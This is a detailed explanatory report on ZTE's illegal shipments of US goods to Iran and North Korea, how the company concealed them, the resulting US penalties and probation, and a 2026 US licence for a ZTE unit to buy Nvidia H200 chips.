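# ZTE's US export violations and its 2026 licence to buy Nvidia H200 chips

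## ZTE and the US export rules it is subject to

ZTE Corporation, short for Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment, is a Chinese maker of smartphones and equipment for mobile and landline networks, based in Shenzhen. In 2018 it ranked second among telecoms equipment makers in China, behind Huawei, and fourth in the world, according to *ZTE Trade Controls Denial Order*, a briefing by the American law firm Orrick. The company has close ties to the Chinese state. Its controlling shareholder at about that time was a holding company owned 48.5% by two state-owned aerospace businesses and 49% by a firm belonging to ZTE's founders. The state businesses nominated five of the holding company's nine directors.

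ZTE also depended heavily on American suppliers. Bien Perez of the *South China Morning Post* reported in 2017 that the company imported an estimated $2.6 billion of American hardware and software a year, up to 30% of its total spending on materials. Qualcomm supplied chips for its phones, and Xilinx and Intel's subsidiary Altera supplied chips for its mobile base stations. Fortune (2018) added Lumentum's optical components and possibly Android, the Google operating system on ZTE's phones. Washington cut off these supplies in April 2018, and within a month ZTE announced that its major operations had "ceased" (Lever, 2018, *ZTE woes loom as US-China trade tensions rise*).

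ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran. A year later, the United States cut it off from its suppliers for lying to US officials about how it had disciplined the staff involved. ZTE regained access by paying $1 billion, placing another $400 million in escrow and accepting ten years of probation. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the United States had licensed a ZTE unit, ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd. (ZTE Kangxun), to buy the H200, an advanced AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Whether that licence marks a change in US chip policy toward China depends partly on what the earlier orders against ZTE forbade and which of them remain in force.

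### Why US law reaches a sale from China to Iran

A dealer in Shenzhen who buys a router made in Texas and resells it to a phone company in Tehran can break two sets of US rules. This is true even if no American takes part in the resale and the router never returns to the United States.

The US export rules that ZTE is subject to include the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them. The EAR apply to an item regardless of the nationality of the person holding it, and BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* includes "All U.S. origin items wherever located". A US-origin router in a Shenzhen warehouse is therefore still subject to the EAR. Sending it on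 to Iran is a "reexport", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), in the edition in force during ZTE's violations, defined as a shipment of such items from one foreign country to another. Whether a reexport needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. A router with encryption functions going to Iran would need one.

The other set of rules comes from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces economic sanctions. Under the eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations*, a foreigner may not reexport American goods knowing, or having reason to know, that they are meant for Iran, if exporting them there directly from the United States would have required a licence. The dealer broke this rule because it knew about the Tehran customer. The Texan manufacturer would also have broken the sanctions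 if it had known.

A Chinese product that contains American parts can still be subject to US export rules. The EAR generally exempt a foreign-made product bound for Iran only if controlled American content makes up 10% or less of its value; for most other countries the ceiling is 25%. OFAC applies a similar 10% test. These thresholds mattered to ZTE because it put American components into its own network equipment. The EAR also cover certain goods made abroad with specified American technology or software, so a chip designed in California and fabricated in Taiwan can need a US licence.

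### Licences and the two ways of judging them

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular export, reexport or transfer within a country. An applicant's chances of getting one depend on the licensing policy BIS applies.

Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a licence application unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. BIS applied this policy to ZTE in 2016, and the law firm Winston & Strawn told clients that BIS would approve nothing unless the US government had a compelling reason to do so. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application against stated conditions without presuming refusal, though they can still reject it or attach terms to an approval. A change of policy can therefore open or close a market even though exporters still need a licence. In January 2026, BIS moved H200 exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

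### The Entity List and the denial order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has two main ways of restricting a named foreign company. The milder is the Entity List, which it began in 1997 to stop goods reaching weapons programmes and later widened to cover other threats to US security and foreign policy. BIS can list a company that hasn't broken any export rule. According to the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025), a listing adds licence requirements for the items it specifies. These can be all items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) or a narrower range. BIS usually reviews licence applications under a presumption of denial.

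BIS put ZTE and ZTE Kangxun on the Entity List on 8 March 2016. Sixteen days later, its *Temporary General License* (2016) restored the previous rules for both companies in return for binding commitments to the US government. The licence ran to the end of June, and BIS could renew it for as long as ZTE kept cooperating. Removing a company from the list is harder than loosening its restrictions in this way, because the committee of government departments that manages the list can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

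A denial order is more severe. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the part of the EAR on penalties, allows BIS to issue one as punishment for a violation or, in some circumstances, as a protective step. The order against ZTE, published in the Federal Register (2018), barred ZTE and ZTE Kangxun from taking part in any transaction involving an item exported from the United States and subject to the EAR. They could not buy or finance such items, negotiate or benefit from such transactions, or apply for a licence. The order also barred everyone else, American or foreign, from supplying the two companies with such items or helping them acquire any.

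The ban extended to installation, maintenance and repair, so a German technician, for example, could not have fitted a US part to a machine that ZTE owned. It also covered goods that usually ship without a licence. *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley, noted that the ban stopped sales of even off-the-shelf electronic components and commercial software.

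| | Entity listing | Denial order |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ground | Conduct, or a risk of conduct, contrary to US security or foreign policy interests | A violation of the export rules |
| Supplying the company | Needs a licence for the items specified | Forbidden for all items subject to the EAR |
| The company's own dealings | May buy under a supplier's licence | May not buy such items, or seek or use a licence |
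| Buying from the company | Lawful in itself, though BIS advises caution over US-origin goods | Forbidden for items exported from the United States |

Under the denial order, ZTE could still trade in goods with no connection to the EAR, Orrick pointed out, and BIS could authorise individual dealings on written request. The order also did not directly bind ZTE subsidiaries unless they were acting for the two companies it named. BIS's 2025 guidance on the Entity List treats legally separate affiliates in much the same way. But BIS restricted ZTE Kangxun, the unit that later received the H200 licence, by name in both 2016 and 2018, so the earlier measures applied to it directly.

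### Suspended orders

BIS can also impose a denial order but suspend it while the company keeps to the conditions of its probation. If the company breaks them, BIS can activate the order. ZTE accepted a seven-year suspended order in March 2017, and BIS activated it in April 2018. BIS had to notify ZTE and allow it to respond, but did not need a trial.

The June 2018 settlement that ended the ban put ZTE on probation for ten years. Under the *Superseding Settlement Agreement* with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), ZTE could lose $400 million held in escrow and face a second ban, currently suspended, if it fails to comply. This ban would last ten years from the date BIS finds the failure, according to the bureau's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018), so a breach found in 2027 could cut ZTE off from US exports until 2037. The probation was still in force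 when ZTE received its H200 licence.

### Sanctions and criminal prosecution

OFAC acts separately from BIS, and the same shipment can break both agencies' rules. OFAC is best known for its list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze, but it can also impose civil penalties without listing anyone, as it did with ZTE. Its *Enforcement Information for March 7, 2017* (2017) lists three kinds of apparent violation: supplying Iran from the United States, reexporting American goods to Iran from a third country, and evading the sanctions.

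The Justice Department prosecutes violations. In ZTE's case it used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president restrict foreign commerce during a declared national emergency. The Export Administration Act, the legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), lapsed in August 2001, and successive presidents used IEEPA to keep the regulations in force until Congress passed a new export control law in 2018. A wilful breach of the EAR in those years was therefore a crime under IEEPA, as was a wilful breach of the Iran sanctions. The maximum penalty in the text published by Civic Source is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

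Prosecutors charged ZTE with conspiring to violate IEEPA, obstructing justice and making a false statement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*. ZTE pleaded guilty on 22 March 2017, according to *ZTE Corporation pleads guilty in Dallas to violating US sanctions laws* (2017), an announcement by ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, which helped investigate the case.

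### The H200 and the chip controls before December 2025

The H200 is a data-centre chip for training and running large AI models. Nvidia first shipped it in 2024. The US government argues for restricting such chips because they could help China modernise its armed forces, according to a July 2026 Reuters report carried by The Standard.

BIS grades AI chips largely by "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. That is between six and seven times the score of the H20 (about 2,370), a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, and a little under half that of Nvidia's B200 (about 36,000), from the newer Blackwell generation.

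The first of those gaps is narrower in memory speed. The H200 moves 4.8 terabytes of data a second between its memory and its processor, compared with 4 for the H20 and about 8 for the B200. Memory speed often limits how fast a trained model can produce text, so the H20 is more useful for running models than one would expect from its score. Training depends more on raw computation, where the H200 has a large advantage over the H20.

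BIS has controlled these chips since October 2022, when it began requiring licences to export chips to China if they exceeded set levels of computing power and chip-to-chip data speed. That stopped ordinary sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to these chips by dropping the data-speed test and relying on processing performance. The H20 was just under the new limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well. It said in July that it would grant these licences, and in August President Trump announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue. Licence applications for the H200 remained under a presumption of denial throughout.

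### Timeline of the ZTE case

- **January 2010:** The period of ZTE's illegal shipments to Iran begins.
- **March 2012:** Reuters reports on ZTE's sales to Iran, and ZTE pauses new shipments of US equipment.
- **November 2013:** ZTE has resumed its Iran business by this date, while under US investigation.
- **8 March 2016:** BIS adds ZTE and ZTE Kangxun to the Entity List.
- **24 March 2016:** BIS temporarily lifts the effect of the listing for both companies.
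- **7 March 2017:** The US government announces ZTE's plea agreement and its settlements with BIS and OFAC.
- **22 March 2017:** ZTE pleads guilty in federal court in Dallas.
- **23 March 2017:** BIS approves its settlement, with a seven-year suspended denial order.
- **29 March 2017:** BIS removes ZTE and ZTE Kangxun from the Entity List.
- **6 March 2018:** ZTE admits to BIS that it made false statements about disciplining staff.
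- **15 April 2018:** BIS activates the denial order.
- **8 June 2018:** BIS approves a new settlement, with ten years of probation.
- **13 July 2018:** BIS ends the active denial order after ZTE pays $1 billion and funds the escrow account.
- **22 March 2022:** ZTE's criminal probation ends; its probation with BIS continues.
- **January 2026:** BIS adopts case-by-case review for H200 exports to China.
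- **July 2026:** Reuters reports that ZTE Kangxun has US permission to buy H200 chips.
- **June 2028:** ZTE's ten-year probation with BIS is due to end.

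## How ZTE supplied Iran and North Korea and hid it, 2010 to 2016

The most detailed account of ZTE's Iranian business is the US Department of Justice's *Factual Resume*, a statement of facts that lists the Iranian shipments by date and value. ZTE signed it and admitted it was true as part of its plea deal in March 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered much of the same conduct, and added allegations about North Korea, in a charging letter attached to its *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd*. ZTE admitted those allegations too, and promised not to deny them in public. Both documents came out of negotiations, so they may leave things out.

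### The two Iranian contracts

In early 2010 ZTE began bidding for two large network projects in Iran. The Justice Department did not name the customers, but BIS identified them as the Telecommunications Company of Iran (TCI) and Ertebatat Tamin Shams Novin (Tamin), a mobile operator later called Rightel. TCI controlled Iran's fixed-line network and was the country's largest internet provider. Its majority owner was a consortium owned or controlled by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Tamin, founded in 2007 by a state-owned investment fund for Iran's social security system, held the licence for the country's third mobile network.

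ZTE signed the TCI contract, worth €98.6 million (about $130 million), on 28 December 2010. It agreed to expand TCI's networks with switches, routers, mobile base stations and broadband equipment, and to supply the ZXMT, a surveillance system for law enforcement that ZTE made itself. The parties later raised the contract's value to about $160 million. In their final amendment, they kept that price but cut the amount of ZTE-made equipment and added more American items.

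The Tamin contract, signed on 22 November 2010, is harder to value. It was a framework agreement worth €1.45 billion, or nearly $2 billion. Goodson and Lincy (2017), in *Lesson Learned or Business as Usual?*, a report for the monitoring website Iran Watch, added this to the TCI contract and put ZTE's Iranian deals at over $2 billion. But ZTE had won only part of the work under the framework. Tamin's first purchase order, in December 2010, was for about $165 million of equipment at 1,002 cell sites. The two companies cut the number of sites to 500 in May 2011 and to 130 by April 2012, without changing the order's dollar value. The purchase order is probably a better guide to how much business ZTE expected than the framework's value.

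ZTE's connections in China helped it compete for this work. In July 2010 its chief executive met Tamin officials and stressed that the company had links to the Chinese government and could help Tamin borrow from Chinese banks. ZTE agreed to provide 85% of the financing under the contract.

ZTE won the Iranian contracts partly because it was willing to supply American equipment. Many of the American items had no suitable foreign substitute, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement*, and the Iranian customers wanted American goods even where the projects did not technically need them. ZTE knew that it needed US licences but believed they were practically impossible to get, and it never applied for one.

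### Buying, packing and shipping the goods

Four parties signed each contract: the Iranian customer, ZTE, ZTE's Tehran subsidiary ZTE Parsian, and a small Chinese trading company called Beijing 8 Star. Two ZTE employees had set up 8 Star as a side business in 2009, and ZTE then gave it capital and took control. Under the contract, ZTE would supply its own equipment, ZTE Parsian would provide services and local materials, and 8 Star would supply "relevant third-party equipment", which mostly meant goods covered by US export law. ZTE called 8 Star an "isolation company" and intended that American officials who traced a router to Tehran would find 8 Star's name on the paperwork.

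ZTE Kangxun, the unit that would receive the H200 licence in 2026, was ZTE's international procurement arm. For the Tamin project, ZTE wanted it to buy the American goods and resell them to 8 Star, which would export them to Iran.

The plan failed because 8 Star had no credit record or trading history. Suppliers declined to deal with it, and ZTE expected Chinese customs to stop its shipments often. ZTE then tried what it called "partial isolation", in which ZTE Kangxun would buy the goods, ZTE Corporation would ship the more sensitive American items, and 8 Star would ship the rest. When 8 Star ran into further problems, ZTE usually shipped the American goods itself.

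ZTE bought parts in bulk, every week or month, to cover its contracts around the world, which made it fairly easy to hide its Iranian business from suppliers. An American supplier would see a normal order from a large Chinese customer, while ZTE knew that some of the parts would end up in Iran. In October 2010 ZTE employees circulated a "highly confidential" memorandum on Iranian logistics, with instructions to order recognisable American brands "in batches in the name of other clients".

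To get American goods past customs, ZTE's staff packed them between foreign-made ones and left them off the customs declarations. The Iranian customers still needed to know what they were receiving, so ZTE put a fuller packing list inside the container, where an inspector would see it only after opening the shipment. It ordered staff to keep ZTE's markings off the packing lists and had a second department recheck each shipment. According to OFAC, 8 Star also sent Iran foreign-made goods worth the same amount as the American goods hidden in ZTE's containers, so that it would appear to be doing its share.

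ZTE was shipping to both TCI and Tamin well before it signed their contracts. The shipments varied widely in size. The first on the Justice Department's list, sent to TCI on 16 January 2010, contained $4 of American goods. A shipment to Tamin on 11 July 2011 contained $9.1 million, more than three-quarters of all the American goods Tamin received before ZTE paused the trade in 2012. Another, sent to TCI later that month, contained about $4 million and had a 907-page packing list.

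By OFAC's count, ZTE supplied Iran with about 21.2 million American items over the whole period. About 275,000 of them (1.3%) were on the Commerce Control List, the part of the EAR that lists the goods that need the closest control. These included routers, microprocessors and servers that BIS controlled for reasons such as national security, encryption and anti-terrorism. The sanctions also covered the other, less sensitive items.

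### The 2011 memorandum

By early 2011 ZTE's senior managers had decided that 8 Star wasn't hiding the company's role well enough. They ordered a company-wide team to study the risks from export controls. The Legal Department then drafted a paper titled "Report Regarding Comprehensive Reorganization and Standardization of the Company Export Control Related Matters". By 2 September 2011 the general counsel, the executive vice presidents for sales and for logistics, and the chief executive had signed it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini identifies the chief executive as Shi Lirong.

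ZTE's lawyers told these executives in writing that the company had been sending American parts to Iran, Sudan, North Korea, Syria and Cuba without the necessary licences, and that Iran was the biggest risk. ZTE had tried to put 8 Star between itself and the Iranian customers, but 8 Star was too weak to carry out the work. ZTE was therefore doing most of it, and the lawyers warned that "the risk cut-off is not effective".

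The lawyers also said that if the United States found out, ZTE could face large fines and a ban on buying American products, and its senior managers could go to prison. They cited Chinese companies already on US blacklists and a Chinese executive serving a long sentence in the United States. They noted that some ZTE managers were especially at risk because they sat on the board of its American subsidiary.

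ZTE had also received several warnings by then. In 2005 an American company discovered that ZTE was using its goods in sanctioned countries, and investigated. Hong Kong port authorities seized ZTE shipments four times, and in 2010 the US Commerce Department asked how ZTE managed the goods it bought from America. In its own documents, ZTE called these episodes export control crises.

The legal department's report proposed finding better isolation companies rather than stopping the embargoed projects. It assigned more than 70 named employees from over 20 departments to committees that would manage the projects, and offered an award of 400,000 renminbi (about $64,000) to encourage them to finish their assignments.

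A second internal document, the "Proposal for Import and Export Control Risk Avoidance", went into the mechanics. ZTE marked it top secret and used Iran, under the codename "YL", as the worked example. The proposal compared two ways of organising sales to an embargoed country:

- In the "semi-detached" model, ZTE would still have a visible relationship with the Iranian customer, but on the surface they would trade only in goods that the United States did not control.
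- In the "completely detached" model, ZTE would put extra companies between itself and the customer, so that an outsider would see no trade between them at all.

The proposal criticised ZTE for not following even the semi-detached model. ZTE had taken over 8 Star's obligations and was exporting controlled goods to Iran directly. The proposal urged ZTE to choose a detached model and stick to it.

These papers were important to the later case because prosecutors had to prove that ZTE had acted wilfully. The memorandum was very strong evidence of this, since in it the company's lawyers explained the law to the chief executive and he approved a plan to get around it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* cited the memorandum again in 2018 as part of ZTE's history of deception.

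### Reuters exposes the trade

ZTE had still not fully adopted the detached model for TCI and Tamin when Reuters published its first report on 22 March 2012. Reuters had obtained documents on the TCI contract, including the 907-page packing list. Its report, which NDTV reprinted as *Chinese firm helps Iran spy on citizens*, focused on the surveillance system. Mahmoud Tadjallimehr, a former telecoms project manager in Iran, told Reuters that the system covered the whole country and could locate users and intercept their calls, text messages and emails.

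The packing list included products from Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Oracle, Cisco, Dell, Juniper and Symantec. According to PBS's summary of the report (2012), all the American companies denied knowing about the deal. Their denials are plausible, given how ZTE placed its orders.

Accounts differ on how much of the surveillance system itself was American. According to the Justice Department's statement of facts, Reuters reported that it contained American parts. TradeArabia's *China's ZTE 'planned US computer sale to Iran'*, which summarises a later Reuters report, describes it as non-American equipment that ZTE sold alongside some American goods. Either way, the American goods in the contract were enough to bring the contract under US law.

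That later report, in April 2012, revealed a separate contract that was much smaller than the TCI one. ZTE had signed it in June 2011 with a Chinese trading firm and a unit of the consortium that controlled TCI. It covered €8 million (about $10.5 million) of equipment, including embargoed American computer products.

BIS responded to the March report by subpoenaing ZTE's American subsidiary, ZTE USA, for the TCI contract and packing list. Federal prosecutors in Texas, where ZTE USA had its offices, opened a grand jury investigation. The FBI served a warrant for a company laptop in July 2012 and the first grand jury subpoena in August. Around the time agents searched ZTE's US premises, someone in its legal department in Shenzhen phoned at least one employee in the United States and told him to leave the country, according to OFAC.

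The House Intelligence Committee was already investigating whether ZTE and Huawei posed a security threat, and ZTE refused to answer its questions about the Iranian contracts. Goodson and Lincy note that ZTE argued "at great length" that China's state-secrets laws barred it from handing over internal documents or answering many of the committee's questions.

ZTE kept shipping American goods to Iran into May 2012 and then paused, though ZTE Parsian went on servicing the Iranian networks. ZTE brought several American items back from TCI but none from Tamin. It told the US government and the public that it was winding down its Iranian business. That summer, it made employees who had worked on Iranian sales sign non-disclosure agreements, with a penalty of 1 million renminbi (about $150,000) for breaking them.

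During the pause, in March and April 2013, Iran's TCI paid ZTE $41.2 million for equipment it had already received, which brought its total payments to $68.2 million.

### ZTE resumes shipments through Far East Cable

The pressure to resume shipments came from Iran. In mid-2013 ZTE Parsian's sales team invited a group of executives to Tehran to see how unhappy the customers were. ZTE was worried about contract penalties and about losing the bank guarantees it had given for its performance. The lawyers on the trip, including the head of the Legal Department, opposed resuming shipments. But at a meeting led by the then chief executive in November 2013, senior managers decided to resume them while a federal investigation into the same trade was under way.

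This time ZTE looked for a more credible isolation company. A committee compared candidates by sales, size, cost and willingness to cooperate, and chose Far East Cable, a large manufacturer in Jiangsu province whose parent company was listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. The Justice Department called it only "Chinese Company A", but OFAC named it. Far East Cable already had an import and export business and knew about the US investigation.

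The arrangement came close to the completely detached model of 2011. On 2 December 2013 ZTE agreed to sell Far East Cable about $163 million of telecoms equipment, supposedly for use in China. The agreement did not mention Iran and required the buyer to obey US export law. Far East Cable then signed contracts with TCI, for about $95 million, and with Tamin, for about $100 million. When either Iranian company placed an order, Far East Cable ordered the same goods from ZTE, which bought or made them and removed its logo. Far East Cable then collected the goods from ZTE's warehouse and sent them to Iran.

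ZTE, which still did not know how Reuters had obtained its documents, also tightened secrecy inside the company. Employees now wrote "Qatar" instead of "Iran", and the sales system left out Iranian customers' names. Every other customer's name still appeared, so the blanks must have been fairly easy to spot for anyone who knew what to look for.

The US Department of Justice gives these figures for what ZTE sent to Iran, at the cost to ZTE:

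| Customer and period | Sent through | Shipments | All goods | American goods |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TCI, 2010–2012 | Mostly ZTE itself | 131 | $19.8m | $11.5m |
| Tamin, 2010–2012 | Mostly ZTE itself | 20 | $25.4m | $11.8m |
| TCI, 2014–2016 | Far East Cable | 10 | $13.7m | $6.3m |
| Tamin, 2014–2016 | Far East Cable | 24 | $11.1m | $2.7m |
| Total | | 185 | $70.0m | $32.2m |

(The last column is off by $0.1 million because of rounding.) OFAC's total was higher, at $39.6 million of American goods in 251 transactions. The two agencies evidently counted differently, so both figures are best read as approximate. On the Justice Department's numbers, the resumed trade was well under half the size of the earlier trade. But it damaged ZTE's defence more, because by then the company could not claim that it had misunderstood the rules or that US officials had never raised the matter.

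Goodson and Lincy found outside evidence of Far East Cable's role in commercial trade records, which showed at least 16 of its shipments to Iran. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) charged the company with acting as a "cutout" between ZTE and Iran from September 2014 to January 2016 (*BIS Issues Charging Letter Against Chinese Company Far East Cable*, 2022). The 18 alleged violations involved more than $9.7 million (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Charges Chinese Company With Export Violations Aiding ZTE*, 2022).

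### ZTE deceives its own lawyers

While Far East Cable was collecting goods from the warehouse, ZTE's American defence lawyers were telling the government that the Iranian business had ended. The lawyers believed this because ZTE had given them false information. ZTE's senior managers read and approved the lawyers' statements before each meeting, knowing they were untrue.

According to the Justice Department's record, the lawyers first gave this assurance on 26 August 2014, a week after ZTE had prepared shipments for both TCI and Tamin. On 12 November, the FBI searched offices of ZTE USA. Three days later, a shipment for Tamin with $1.25 million of American goods was on its way. ZTE's chairman met Tamin's chief executive and Iranian officials on 25 November to rebuild the relationship. On 2 December, the lawyers again told the US government that ZTE had stopped.

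ZTE's in-house lawyers also took part. In July 2015 one of them went with the outside lawyers to a meeting and reported there that ZTE was obeying US law. The government did not say this lawyer had been misled, as the outside lawyers had been.

ZTE also tried to deceive the forensic accountants it had hired, at its outside lawyers' request, to search its computer systems and calculate its sales to Iran. It knew that the lawyers would pass the results to the government. In January 2016 the lawyers asked ZTE to give the accountants the wider access they needed to finish. The then chief executive told three senior managers that the IT department had to hide everything about the company's post-March 2012 business with Iran.

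ZTE set up a group of about 13 employees for this purpose, called the "Contract Data Induction Team". From January to March 2016, the team removed traces of the resumed trade from the company's databases, with help from the sales, procurement and finance divisions. ZTE then gave the accountants a falsified database that contained no exports to Iran after 2012. To conceal the team's work, ZTE automatically deleted its members' emails every night. Each member also signed a non-disclosure agreement with a penalty of 1 million renminbi, the same amount that ZTE had set for its Iran sales staff in 2012.

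The deception worked for a while. On 8 January 2016 the lawyers gave the government false sales figures that they thought were close to final. ZTE sent two more shipments for Tamin later that month. On 18 March the lawyers presented false figures again.

### The March 2016 Entity listing

BIS put ZTE, ZTE Kangxun, ZTE Parsian and Beijing 8 Star on the Entity List on 8 March 2016, before that last meeting. It relied mainly on the two internal documents from 2011, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty*. BIS also published the documents, which Akin Gump's *U.S. Export Controls Restrictions Imposed on Chinese Telecommunications Giant ZTE* called an unusual step. China's Commerce Ministry objected strongly to the listing.

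On 24 March, six days after ZTE's lawyers had presented the second set of false figures, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lifted the practical effect of the listing for ZTE and ZTE Kangxun, but not for ZTE Parsian or 8 Star. ZTE was still concealing two years of shipments at the time. It admitted the deception only on 6 April, when it allowed its lawyers to tell the Justice Department that senior managers had lied to them. BIS later treated the concealment as part of the offence because it had helped ZTE to keep receiving American goods that the listing would otherwise have blocked.

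ZTE kept the relief even after it confessed. BIS renewed it four times before taking both companies off the list in March 2017. For this reason, Goodson and Lincy call the listing "largely a symbolic gesture". That fairly describes its effect on ZTE's supplies, which it interrupted for about two weeks. But ZTE had kept to its story through four years of subpoenas and searches, and it gave that story up within a month of the listing. The threat of losing its American suppliers was probably part of the reason.

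### The shipments to North Korea

ZTE also admitted handling equipment for North Korea on 283 occasions between 10 February 2010 and 25 June 2015. The buyer was North Korea's state-owned Korea Posts and Telecommunications Co. ZTE built American parts into telecoms equipment and handed it to the buyer's employees or agents at ZTE's facilities in China, knowing that they would have it driven across the border. Some of the parts were on the Commerce Control List for national security, encryption or anti-terrorism reasons. Sending any item subject to the EAR to North Korea required a licence, which ZTE did not have.

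BIS concluded that ZTE knew this was illegal, for two main reasons. The 2011 memorandum had listed North Korea among the five embargoed countries for which ZTE needed licences. And in January 2011 ZTE USA had signed a chip supply agreement with a large American company, modifying an earlier contract which stated that the products were subject to US export law.

Much less is public about ZTE's trade with North Korea than about its trade with Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security devoted six paragraphs of its charging letter to North Korea and 43 to the Iran conspiracy. It did not disclose the value of the goods, the dates of individual deliveries or the purpose of the equipment. The Justice Department's shipment tables have no North Korean equivalent. It is therefore unclear whether the 283 deliveries amounted to a large network or a long series of small orders, or whether ZTE paused them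 in 2012 as it did with Iran.

ZTE's problem appears to have gone beyond two demanding Iranian customers. It also supplied North Korea, another embargoed country, over much of the same period, and made its last delivery there more than three years after Reuters exposed its Iranian business.

### The 380 violations

In the settlement with BIS, ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun admitted 380 violations of the EAR:

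| Charge | Violations | What it covered |
|---|---:|---|
| Conspiracy | 1 | The Iranian trade from January 2010 to April 2016 |
| Acting with knowledge of a violation | 283 | The North Korean shipments |
| Evasion | 96 | False statements, destroyed or hidden records, and other steps to mislead investigators |

These numbers are a poor measure of how serious each part was, because BIS treated six years of business with Iran as a single conspiracy but counted every North Korean shipment separately. As a result, North Korea makes up about three-quarters of the violations, even though most of the evidence concerns Iran. BIS did not explain how it arrived at 96 counts of evasion. It described the false assurances, the work of the Contract Data Induction Team, the use of "Qatar" as a codename and ZTE's failure to keep records of its Iranian deals, but did not match them to individual counts.

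ZTE Kangxun shared liability for all 380 violations but was not a defendant in the criminal case, in which only ZTE Corporation pleaded guilty. That plea covered only the Iranian trade and its cover-up. ZTE settled civil charges over the North Korean shipments with the Commerce Department.

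## The 2017 guilty plea and the 2018 denial order

On 22 March 2017, ZTE Corporation pleaded guilty before US District Judge Ed Kinkeade in Dallas to three felonies: conspiring to export American goods unlawfully, obstructing justice, and making a false statement to federal investigators. ZTE had agreed its sentence with prosecutors. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement*, the judge could accept that sentence or reject the whole deal, in which case ZTE could withdraw its plea.

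### How the penalties add up

The government announced the settlement as a $1.19 billion penalty. ZTE had to pay $892 million of that, because BIS suspended the remaining $300 million:

| Agency | Penalty | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| Justice Department | Criminal fine | $286,992,532 |
| Justice Department | Forfeiture | $143,496,266 |
| OFAC | Civil penalty | $100,871,266 |
| BIS | Civil penalty, payable | $361,000,000 |
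| | **Payable** | **$892,360,064** |
| BIS | Civil penalty, suspended | $300,000,000 |
| | **Total** | **$1,192,360,064** |

The Justice Department's fine and forfeiture came to $430,488,798. The fine was exactly twice the forfeiture, probably by design. The maximum fine for the conspiracy was the greatest of $1 million, twice ZTE's gain, or twice the losses of others. If prosecutors treated the forfeited $143 million as ZTE's gain, the company agreed to the maximum fine on that count.

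OFAC was nearly as strict, setting its penalty at 95% of the legal maximum of $106,180,280. It classed the case as egregious and noted that ZTE had not come forward voluntarily. It credited ZTE with a clean OFAC record over the previous five years, agreements that gave investigators another 803 days to bring a case, and the records and witnesses that ZTE supplied after March 2016.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the settlement included the largest penalty BIS had imposed until then, OFAC's largest against a company outside finance, and the Justice Department's largest criminal fine under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The $892 million was nearly 13 times what ZTE had spent on all the goods, American or not, that the Justice Department traced to the two Iranian customers.

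Under the plea agreement, the four executives who had signed the 2011 memorandum on evading US law had to leave ZTE within six months, and ZTE had to send the Justice Department proof that they had left. Prosecutors promised not to bring more charges against the company over conduct they already knew about, but kept the right to charge its executives and staff.

### The conditions of probation

ZTE was now on probation with two authorities. The criminal sentence put ZTE Corporation on probation for three years, under a court-appointed monitor. The settlement with BIS put both ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun on probation for seven years from 23 March 2017. For those seven years, the Bureau of Industry and Security required ZTE to:

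- pay BIS $361 million within 60 days, and pay what it owed the Justice Department and OFAC;
- commit no further violation of the EAR, and keep to its agreements with the other two agencies;
- submit six audits of its compliance with US export law, the first three by the court-appointed monitor and the rest by an outside auditor acceptable to BIS;
- keep its export records in the United States or make them fully accessible from there;
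- allow end-use checks on past and future shipments, in China and elsewhere;
- run a "best-in-class" compliance programme and train staff throughout the group, sending BIS the training materials every quarter until 2020;
- report credible evidence of new violations by any part of the group;
- cooperate with investigators, and truthfully disclose any facts about the case that BIS asked for.

ZTE could still withhold material that was legally privileged or that Chinese law treated as a state secret. But if it claimed state secrecy, it had to say how many documents it was withholding, describe each one and confirm that it had asked the Chinese government for permission to release them. That was a stricter rule than ZTE had faced in 2012, when it cited the same secrecy laws to avoid answering Congress. ZTE also acknowledged in the agreement that the contracts, invoices and internal memoranda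 it had already handed over contained no state secrets, and that the Chinese government had not objected to their release.

If ZTE broke any of the conditions, BIS could demand the suspended $300 million, activate a denial order of up to seven years, and refuse or cancel export licences. BIS could decide whether and how far to apply these penalties. But Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said, according to the US Department of Commerce, "If they step out of line, those penalties will be immediately imposed."

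ZTE paid the $361 million on about 19 May 2017, as the June 2018 settlement agreement confirmed. It was already violating its probation when it made the payment.

### Two letters about discipline

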